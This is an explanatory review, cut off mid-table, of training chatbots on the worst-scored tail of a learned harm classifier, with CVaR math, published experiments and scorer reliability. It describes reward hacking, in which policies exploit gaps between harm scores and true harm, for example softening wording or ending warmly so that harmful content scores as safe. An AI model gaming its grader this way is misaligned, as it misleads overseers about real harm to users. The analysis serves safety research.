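# Goodhart effects when optimizing the tail of a learned harm classifier

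## What does it mean to train a chatbot on its worst harm scores?

After teaching a language model to predict text, companies that build chatbots train it further on its answers to prompts. A second model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to improve its scores. Some of the scores measure harm, such as whether an answer helps someone build a weapon or encourages a suicidal user. Most training of this kind tries to improve the average score. A developer who cares mainly about rare disasters can instead use a tail objective, which counts only the worst-scored fraction of conversations.

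The grader is itself a learned model, and it makes mistakes. Under Goodhart's law, an observation from economics, a measure becomes less trustworthy once people optimize it. A tail objective optimizes only the few conversations that the grader scored as worst, so the grader's mistakes might do more damage than they would if training optimized the average score.

### Learning from a score

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule for responding. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. In each round of reinforcement learning, the developer draws a batch of prompts, the policy generates responses, the scorer returns a number for each one, and the algorithm changes $\theta$ slightly to make well-scored responses more likely and badly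 scored ones less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how this differs from training a program to play a game. The reward comes from another trained model rather than the rules of a game, and it usually covers a whole response. An episode is normally one prompt and one response, but a developer can also treat a conversation of many turns as a single episode, which is the case that matters here.

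The standard rule for the update is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the reward of a sampled response, and $b$ is a baseline, often the batch average. The last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that response more likely. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. In a conversation, the user's messages add no terms to the formula, because $\theta$ does not affect how a user replies to a given message.

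Pushed hard enough, this process can go off the rails. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The usual restraint is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a training cost for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

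The penalty is about $2.3\beta$ for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start. The average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. This helps with a learned scorer because, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it keeps the policy near the training distribution, where the scorer has seen comparable text. Lambert describes the penalty as still the most popular restraint in 2026 for training on human preferences. Developers who train models to reason often leave it out, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples.

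### Where a harm score comes from

A harm scorer is a learned classifier, cost model or language-model judge that gives a response or conversation a harm score, often a probability. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a full recipe for training one. Crowdworkers read question-answer pairs and marked a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked two answers to the same question by harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. The team then trained a cost model on both kinds of label at once. The training loss pushes the score of the more harmful of two answers above the score of the other. It also pushes the scores of answers marked unsafe above zero and the scores of those marked safe below zero.

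Newer scorers are trained on far more data, much of it machine-made. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. It was trained on 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples. On a set that humans had annotated, their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that falls both when a classifier misses harm and when it flags harmless text), though the team acknowledges that noise remained in the labels. Any harm score also depends partly on which examples people chose to collect. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier became more permissive, and some borderline cases moved from unsafe to safe.

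*ThinkSafe* (2026) turns a guard model's verdict into a reward by dividing the probability the guard assigns to the word "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". One minus that reward is a harm score. If the guard assigns 0.6 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "safe", the harm score is 0.75. For multi-turn conversations, the evaluation in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) runs the guard on every assistant turn and counts the conversation as unsafe if any turn fails, which amounts to judging it by its worst turn.

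Companies train commercial chatbots on scores like these. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score between 0 and 1, so an answer with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is.

### What the average hides

Suppose a harm scorer grades ten conversations with one chatbot. The numbers are invented.

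| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

The scores add up to 1.50, so the mean is 0.15. A chatbot that scored exactly 0.15 in every conversation would have the same mean and no severe case. The mean can even improve while the severe case gets worse. If the eight mildest conversations all fell to 0.01 and the tenth rose from 0.94 to 0.99, the mean would drop to 0.137.

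Dai and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They began by requiring every response to stay below the harm threshold, found that reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, and settled for a limit on the average cost. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied a tail objective to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They object that good outputs can offset bad ones under such a limit.

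The measure they turned to is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance. Let $S$ be the harm score of a randomly drawn conversation and let $\alpha$ be the size of the worst fraction, so that $\alpha = 0.01$ means the worst 1%. The quantile $q_\alpha$ is the score that marks off this fraction: a share $\alpha$ of conversations score $q_\alpha$ or higher. CVaR is the average score within it:

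$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\,[\,S \mid S \ge q_\alpha\,]$$

With ten conversations and $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fraction is conversations 9 and 10. The quantile is 0.30, and CVaR is $(0.30 + 0.94)/2 = 0.62$, about four times the mean. For the chatbot that always scores 0.15, CVaR is also 0.15. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR weights all conversations equally and is the same as the mean. Lowering $\alpha$ limits the average to a smaller set of the worst conversations.

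Work on reinforcement learning usually measures payoffs, so its worst cases are the lowest values and the inequality is reversed. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses losses, where high is bad, as with harm scores, and also gives an equivalent dual form of CVaR.

### Which conversations move the model

To train on CVaR, a developer needs its gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived one that needs only sampled episodes. With the sign turned round for harm, and with a batch of $N$ conversations, it reads:

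$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[S_i \ge \hat q_\alpha]\,(S_i - \hat q_\alpha) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens (roughly, words) that the policy produced in conversation $i$, where $a_{i,t}$ is the token and $s_{i,t}$ is the text before it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for conversations at or beyond the estimated quantile $\hat q_\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Training moves $\theta$ against this gradient, which makes the worst-scored conversations less likely.

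In the example, the quantile is 0.30. Conversation 10 gets a weight of $0.94 - 0.30 = 0.64$ before the division by $\alpha N = 2$. Conversation 9 is exactly at the cutoff and the other eight are below it, so all nine get zero weight and conversation 10 alone determines the training step.

Subtracting $\hat q_\alpha$ is necessary here, although ordinary policy gradients allow any constant baseline. When $\theta$ changes, the cutoff moves too, and conversations cross it in both directions. Subtracting the quantile gives a conversation at the cutoff zero weight, so these crossings do not distort the estimate. Tamar and colleagues show that if a developer skips this step and runs the ordinary gradient on the worst cases, the estimate does not converge to the right answer, and its error can be arbitrarily large.

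The main practical difference from average training is that tail training ignores the scores of conversations below the cutoff. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, consider this a defect because the algorithm discards a share $1-\alpha$ of its data, including every success it could have learned from. In average training with a baseline of 0.15, a conversation that scores 0.02 gets a small push towards being more likely. Under the tail objective, its score gives it no push in either direction. Its probability can still change, because the same parameters produce every response, and a step that suppresses one conversation can alter others.

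The KL penalty still limits how much the chatbot changes on low-scoring conversations if the developer adds it as a separate term over the whole batch. If the developer instead includes the penalty in each conversation's reward and then discards the conversations outside the tail, it no longer applies to the discarded ones.

With this formula, small values of $\alpha$ make training noisy. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a batch of 500 conversations has a tail of five, one of which sets the cutoff and gets zero weight. Luo and Delage point out that the gradient vanishes if every case in the tail has the same score, because each score then equals the quantile and all the weights are zero. A harm scorer that outputs only yes or no would cause this whenever it flagged more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch, so tail training works better with graded scores.

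### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far treats the harm score as if it were the harm itself. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the familiar wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

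*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure that the law covers. It describes them using a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy for it.

- Regressional Goodhart: cases selected for an extreme score are on average less extreme in truth, because selection also picks up the proxy's errors.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization pushes the system into unusual territory, where the relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases no longer does.
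- Causal Goodhart: the regulator's own intervention changes or cuts the causal link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with goals of its own, acts in a way that breaks the link.

Regressional Goodhart effects don't require training. Sorting old transcripts by harm score and reading the top 1% is enough to produce them. A KL penalty guards against extremal Goodhart effects to the extent that it keeps the policy near text that resembles the scorer's training data.

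The adversarial kind fits less neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant had separate parties in mind, such as the people in a story about colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones, and a policy in training is not a separate party in that sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) still applies the term to cases where the policy "actively manipulates the proxy", but sets them aside on the ground that its models were too weak for such strategies. The term is also useful in a broader sense that doesn't require scheming. The training update favours whatever lowers a harmful answer's score, even if that is only softer wording that leaves the harm intact. The policy then ends up exploiting the gap between score and harm, whether or not anything in it represents that gap. The cobra story is still the closest of the original cases, because there too the regulator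 rewarded people according to the proxy.

### Worst-scored is not most harmful

True harm is the harm a conversation actually does, and the harm score is an estimate of it. Once a developer sets the threshold above which a score counts as "harmful", every conversation falls into one of four cells.

| | Scorer rates it harmful | Scorer rates it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation is harmful | Caught harm | Miss |
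| Conversation is harmless | False alarm | Correct pass |

A confident miss is a harmful case that the scorer rates as safe with high confidence. Moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and some systems use two models to avoid this tradeoff. In the mental-health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a fast classifier flags users' messages for possible suicide risk and misses few real cases, then a slower language model filters out the false alarms.

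Current scorers produce cases in all four cells. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 83.7 out of 100 over seven tests of response classification, but only 69.8 on the one built from Safe RLHF data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports two false alarms, in which the Safe RLHF cost model scored harmless exchanges as 0.80 and 0.70 unsafe. One of the exchanges was about a jailbreak scene in a book. The paper attributes these errors to the training data. Ten answers to one question yield ten safety labels but 45 pairwise comparisons, and each comparison forces the model to score one answer as worse even when both are benign.

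The ten invented conversations show how this affects a tail objective if we assign each one a true harm. Conversation 10 has a true harm of 0.9. Conversation 9, which scored 0.30, is a novelist asking about a fictional poisoner, and its true harm is zero. In conversation 6, which scored 0.02, the chatbot kindly and fluently encourages a user to stop taking heart medication, and the true harm is 0.8. The other seven do no harm. The two worst-scored conversations have an average score of 0.62 and an average true harm of 0.45, while the two most harmful conversations, 6 and 10, have an average true harm of 0.85. Conversation 6, a confident miss, gets zero weight in the CVaR gradient.

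The tail also differs from the set of conversations in the "rates it harmful" column, because that column uses a fixed score threshold, while the tail is defined by a quantile that moves with the policy. Once training has lowered most scores, the worst 20% may consist entirely of conversations that the scorer rates as safe, and the tail objective will still penalize them.

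## Have language models been trained this way, and did it reduce harm?

Researchers have trained language models on tail objectives in several published experiments, none with a model much larger than eight billion parameters. The worst scores improved, but it is much less clear that true harm fell, because the model that supplied the training reward usually graded the results too.

### How RA-RLHF works

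Chaudhary and colleagues call their method RA-RLHF, for risk-averse reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested it on text completion rather than chat. In most runs, the policy was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. The other two were to continue comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (the Jigsaw dataset) and passages of web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without being toxic. One public classifier scored sentiment and another scored toxicity. The scores served as rewards, so higher is better here and the tail consists of the lowest scores.

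The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on positive or non-toxic texts, so that it would produce some good completions from the start. Each iteration of reinforcement learning then has four steps:

1. The policy continues each of 128 prompts.
2. The classifier scores the results.
3. The algorithm ranks the episodes and keeps the $B_0$ with the lowest returns.
4. It updates the policy from those episodes alone.

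For the first $i_0$ iterations, $B_0$ is the whole batch, because a policy that trains only on failures has no successes to learn from. After that the batch shrinks at a constant rate:

$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B\cdot\max\big(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\Big\rceil,\qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil \rho M\rceil-i_0}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the current iteration, $M$ is the total number of iterations, and $\rho$ is the share of training after which the tail stops shrinking. For film reviews the team used $M = 194$, $i_0 = 30$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. With these values, the algorithm keeps 128 episodes at iteration 30, about 90 at iteration 107, and 52 from iteration 185 onwards, which covers only the last ten iterations. For the Wikipedia comments $\alpha$ was 0.2, which leaves 26 episodes at the end. Both tails are much broader than the worst 1% of conversations.

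RA-RLHF only approximates the CVaR gradient, because it does not subtract the quantile. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm in which a second network predicts the reward and the update depends on how far the outcome is above or below that prediction. The code then rescales these differences and shifts them to average zero. As a result, training makes some of the text in the selected episodes more likely, even though all of those episodes scored badly compared with the rest of the batch.

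The KL penalty also covers only the selected episodes, because Chaudhary and colleagues made it part of each episode's reward. During training, they raise its strength $\beta$ when the measured KL divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence falls short, but they measure the divergence on the selected episodes too. The penalty therefore does not respond if the policy drifts on text that the classifier scores as harmless, including harmful text that it confidently misclassifies.

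### The scores improved

The main results are average scores on the hardest prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | −2.47 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.15 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

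On the two toxicity tasks, the gap between the methods is several times the variation between runs. On film reviews, both the gap and the variation are larger, and three runs are too few to estimate the gap precisely. The classifier's scores also determined which prompts counted as hard. In the film task, the hardest prompts are those whose openings scored −2.5 or below, so the test would exclude a negative opening that the classifier wrongly scored as positive.

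RA-RLHF seems to reduce fluency only slightly. On film reviews, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a given text, was 44.3 with ordinary RLHF and 47.4 with RA-RLHF. However, the team computed it on a fixed set of positive texts from the dataset, so it measures how well the policy still predicts human writing, not whether the policy's own continuations make sense.

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2 raised the average sentiment score over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.74 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 47.5 to 48.6. The score rose by 0.17 in the first step but only 0.02 in the second, while perplexity rose by about the same amount each time.

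RA-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on the average over all prompts, which is odd because ordinary RLHF optimizes that average. It scored 4.58 against 4.29 on web text, and 1.24 against 1.01 on film reviews with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, each in a single run. Ordinary RLHF may not have finished learning, or the hard prompts may have had the most room for improvement. RA-RLHF may also have moved further from the starting model. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute its higher perplexity to "more aggressive adjustments". If so, some of its advantage comes from stronger optimization rather than from the tail objective, and a fair test of that objective would compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

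### What a better score can consist of

One of the paper's samples opens with an unfinished review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The classifier scored this opening −2.99. The ordinary RLHF policy continued with confused text that ends up calling it a good movie, and scored −1.50. The RA-RLHF policy wrote that the acting "was fantastic" and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over, and scored +0.69.

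The task was to write a positive continuation, so the policy did what it was rewarded for. But the review now contradicts itself, because the condemnation is still there. The score rose because praise followed the condemnation. A harm scorer with the same weakness would give a better score to dangerous advice that ended warmly.

The toxicity samples are more encouraging. One prompt was the start of an insult containing the unfinished phrase "stupid, unthinking". The model trained with ordinary RLHF continued with more abuse and scored −3.47. The RA-RLHF model completed the phrase with "decision", followed it with a request for someone to be accountable and fix it, and scored +0.49. Most readers would agree that the RA-RLHF continuation is less toxic.

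Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether the model was getting high scores in the crudest way, by repeating a word like "great" until the text ends. RA-RLHF's continuations were about as long as those from ordinary RLHF, and their two-word sequences were equally varied. This rules out simple repetition, but these checks would not detect the contradictory review.

### Why the training scorer cannot settle the question

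In all three tasks, the classifier that supplied the reward also produced the scores in the table, and no human graded the outputs. To see why this matters, write the harm score as $S = H + E$, where $H$ is true harm and $E$ is the scorer's error. When training changes the policy, the averages change by

$$\Delta S = \Delta H + \Delta E$$

Suppose the average harm score on hard prompts falls from 0.60 to 0.20 after training. True harm may have fallen by 0.40 while the scorer's average error stayed at zero, or true harm may be unchanged while the average error moved from zero to −0.40. The scorer used in training gives an average of 0.20 in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish success from a complete Goodhart failure.

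Testing on new prompts shows that the policy has not merely memorized its training prompts, but it does not solve this problem, because a style that earns undeserved scores carries over to new prompts. Repeating the training with other random seeds doesn't help either, since every run uses the same scorer.

The scorer's accuracy on ordinary text is also weak evidence that it scores the policy's outputs accurately. The toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.98 in the competition that produced the Jigsaw data, which means that it ranked a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 98% of the time. But the people who wrote those comments were not trying to get low toxicity scores, and the policy has been trained for hundreds of rounds to do so. Only a measurement with different errors, such as human labels or a judge not used in training, can separate $\Delta H$ from $\Delta E$.

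### One policy with an adjustable tail

RA-RLHF produces a policy for one fixed $\alpha$. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a developer can choose how cautious it should be after training. They replace the ranking step with another form of CVaR. For a reward $Z$, where low values are bad,

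$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, so only rewards below the threshold $\eta$ reduce the total. The best threshold is the quantile. A small network, trained alongside the policy, learns to predict it for each prompt and each $\alpha$.

The two methods also define the tail differently. RA-RLHF ranks continuations of many prompts together, so its tail fills up with continuations of difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst fraction of the responses to each prompt separately. In their tests, they sample 64 responses per prompt and, for $\alpha = 0.2$, average the 13 lowest scores.

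The paper's baselines were RA-RLHF policies trained at fixed values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, where 0.9 is close to training on the mean. One task was to answer harmful requests safely, scored by a public cost model from the Safe RLHF team. With the sign flipped so that higher is safer, the 70-million-parameter policy trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ averaged 8.48 on its worst 20% of responses, compared with 5.57 for the one trained at $\alpha = 0.9$. The adjustable policy reached 8.54. The same model provided the reward and graded the results, as in the paper's film and toxicity tasks.

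These figures are hard to rely on because the differences between model sizes are too uniform. The tables give twenty averages on the harmful-request task for the RA-RLHF policies trained at fixed values. All twenty are exactly 0.05 higher for a 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter one, and all are 0.11 or 0.12 higher for an eight-billion-parameter model. The reported standard deviations between runs are around 0.2, so separate training runs should not produce such consistent differences. The figures deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

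Liu and colleagues also had a separate judge, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On harmful requests, the untrained model won none of its comparisons with the adjustable policy. This is independent evidence that training made the responses safer than those of a very small untrained model. It does not show whether training on the tail works better than training on the average, because every trained policy in these comparisons targeted the same tail level as its opponent.

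The paper's sample answers again show that scores can track harm loosely. Asked how to make poison to kill a boss, the policy with $\alpha = 0.6$ refused in a few sentences and scored 1.51. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it refused at greater length, added some confused career advice, and scored 4.53. Neither answer explained how to make poison. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the policy suggested that anyone making a lethal poison should do it under professional supervision and scored −2.29, which seems appropriate.

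### A test with an outside judge

The most informative comparison comes from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Safe RLHF limits a policy's average harm cost. Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. If $Q_\theta(q)$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ are the costs at quantile $q$ for the policy and the starting model, training must satisfy

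$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The integral adds up the improvements over the starting model, and the weight $w(q)$ sets how much each quantile counts. Equal weights make the constraint resemble a limit on the average. Putting all the weight on the top 10% of costs turns it into a CVaR constraint with $\alpha = 0.1$. Quantiles where the policy is worse than the starting model count as zero, so they do not cancel improvements elsewhere.

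The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with several choices of $w$, and also with ordinary Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The training cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost. A tail objective should produce this trade-off, but so far the evidence for it comes only from the cost model used in training.

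Chittepu and colleagues then tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini, which had not supplied any reward, judged which response in each pair was less harmful. These are the results against Safe RLHF in percent, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

| Weighting in RAD | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
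| Equal weights | 38.0 (6.9) | 22.2 (15.0) | 39.8 (8.4) |
| CVaR, top 10% of costs | 28.6 (7.8) | 46.5 (2.1) | 24.9 (6.6) |
| Power, weight rising smoothly with cost | 30.4 (2.0) | 48.9 (1.1) | 20.7 (2.7) |

The CVaR version's 3.7-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is best treated as a draw. The power weighting leads by almost ten points, with much less variation. Both versions and Safe RLHF easily beat the starting model, winning about 70% of comparisons and losing 11 to 14%. In this case, an outside judge's ratings also indicate that training reduced harm.

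This is also the best evidence against the idea that tail training mostly teaches a policy to exploit its scorer. If tail training had this effect much more than training on average cost does, the tail-weighted versions should have lost ground to Safe RLHF when the grader changed, and they did not. The evidence is limited, though, because pairwise win rates count small and large differences equally and so don't measure how bad the worst responses were. GPT-4o-mini may also miss some of the same harms as the cost model. RAD and Safe RLHF use different training algorithms, and the judge never compared the CVaR version directly with the equal-weight version, which would have been a cleaner test.

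### Training without a scorer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, use no separate reward model. They train directly on about 27,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, first for helpfulness and then for safety. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. An added term applies CVaR, or a similar risk measure, to changes in the probabilities of the next token. The tail therefore consists of possible next tokens rather than the worst-scored conversations.

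DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in training, compared responses to 83 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. The new method did better than Safe RLHF and SACPO, a similar two-step method without the risk measure. But 83 prompts are too few to show much about rare catastrophic answers. A policy that gave catastrophic answers to 1% of such prompts would give none in 43% of passes through the set.

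A second test used R-Judge, a collection of 569 multi-turn interactions. The CVaR version detected 81% of the harmful cases and correctly cleared 49% of the harmless ones, compared with 83% and 23% for SACPO. It therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more harmful cases. These figures measure how well a model recognizes harm, not how rarely it causes harm. Neither test can show what happens when a policy optimizes against the tail of a learned scorer, because training didn't use one.

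### The missing experiment

A direct test would train one policy to reduce the average harm score and another to reduce the tail, using the same scorer, algorithm and final KL divergence from the starting model. People would then label both policies' responses without seeing the scores. None of the evaluations above does this. Chittepu and colleagues come closest, but they use a language model instead of people to label the responses.

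Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing a learned score may lead to reward hacking or superficial improvements, and they leave human evaluation to future work. For that evaluation, they propose having people score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. Human scores would then determine which responses are in the tail, so a harmful response would count even if the classifier had rated it safe.

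## Why might harm scorers be least reliable on the most serious conversations?

Human labels are most useful if the scorer makes its mistakes where the harm is greatest, and there are four reasons to suspect that it does. Severe conversations are rare, so the scorer is trained on few real ones. Experts disagree about how to judge them. Their meaning often builds up over many turns. Finally, as training changes the policy, the policy's text becomes less like the examples the scorer was trained on.

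The severity of a conversation is how much harm it does, which is different from its subtlety, or how hard that harm is to see in the text. A reply that gives a suicidal user a method is severe and blatant. A chatbot that warmly agrees with a user's delusion for three weeks may do as much damage without producing one alarming sentence. A scorer could be very good at catching the first kind of harm and poor at catching the second.

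### How rare are severe conversations?

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives estimates for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

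The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million fell into each of the other two groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but does not update the percentages.

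These figures are counts of users in trouble, not of harmful replies. If the chatbot responds well to someone in crisis, the conversation may do no harm, so severely harmful conversations are probably even rarer.

The most serious conversations are rare, so even an accurate scorer can raise more false alarms than correct flags. For example, about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis. Suppose a scorer catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and said it has to accept false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. It also warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the estimates a lot.

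The five misses are harder to study than the false alarms because they are scattered among almost a million unflagged messages. A reviewer sampling those messages at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one miss. Developers therefore also test their systems on conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI chose test cases likely to provoke bad responses, and it cautions that error rates on them do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

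Developers can make up for scarce training data by collecting or writing severe examples. But they tend to collect the kinds of harm they already know how to recognize, so the training data still has too few subtle examples. OpenAI's figures show that severe cases are rare, but not whether its scorers are less accurate on them, because OpenAI didn't publish what share of real cases its detectors catch or what share of their flags are correct.

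### Do experts agree about severe cases?

A scorer trained on human labels also learns the labellers' disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with a shared rubric, then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

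The raters agreed poorly, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. The correlation was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Across the eight factors it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

Ratings of the same reply varied most on some of the most dangerous topics. On average, a rating differed from the reply's mean rating by 0.60 points where the risk was reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 points for ADHD. The gap between the suicide and ADHD figures is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The pattern by severity is weaker, with average differences of 0.55 points for high-severity cases, 0.50 for moderate ones and 0.51 for mild ones.

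Much of the disagreement was about which standard to apply. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for respecting the limits of an AI system, because this rater reserved high marks for replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pretend to be therapy. Averaging their ratings produces a label that neither would defend, and hiring more psychiatrists would not settle which standard is right.

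However, the low correlations probably overstate the problem. An intraclass correlation falls when the rated items are alike, because raters have little real difference to detect. The strictest psychiatrist averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5 on the two harm factors, so those ratings were bunched at one end of the scale. A sample with more plainly dangerous replies might have produced better agreement. The psychiatrists also saw only single replies, without the surrounding conversation.

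Other clinicians agreed much more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where they used a rubric called VERA-MH to rate simulated conversations with users at risk of suicide. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance, and adding GPT-4o as another rater left it almost unchanged at 0.76. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), narrower questions and a fixed path through them helped raise agreement between clinicians and model judges. People may find it easier to agree on what a reply contains than on how much damage it could do.

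Even this result is weak evidence about the very worst replies. On the part of the rubric that covers the limits of an AI's role, GPT-4o gave only three ratings of high potential for harm. Two of them were given because the chatbot had shared information about suicide methods, and two examples are too few to estimate agreement on such replies.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This is weaker agreement than the 0.77 above, which is corrected for chance, while OpenAI's figure is not. If half the responses were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the corrected agreement would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

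For psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between non-specialist human raters who applied criteria written with psychologists and psychiatrists. A single model judge matched their consensus slightly better than a panel of models did. The team left expert raters for future work, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would give the same answers.

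Experts in these studies agree tolerably on specific questions about severe harm but poorly on broad ones, so the studies don't support a general claim that experts can't agree on severe harm. Developers who train a scorer on broad ratings of harm should still expect noisy labels.

### Harm spread over many turns

A user can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look fairly ordinary. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, built a benchmark called HarmAmp to study this. They tested 132 harmful objectives in two ways. In the single-turn version, the user stated the whole objective in one request. In the multi-turn version, a language model played the user and pursued the same objective, following plans that averaged about four steps. They used WildGuard, a public harm classifier, to check whether the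 assistant produced harmful content.

| Assistant | Harmful, single turn | Harmful, several turns |
|---|---|---|
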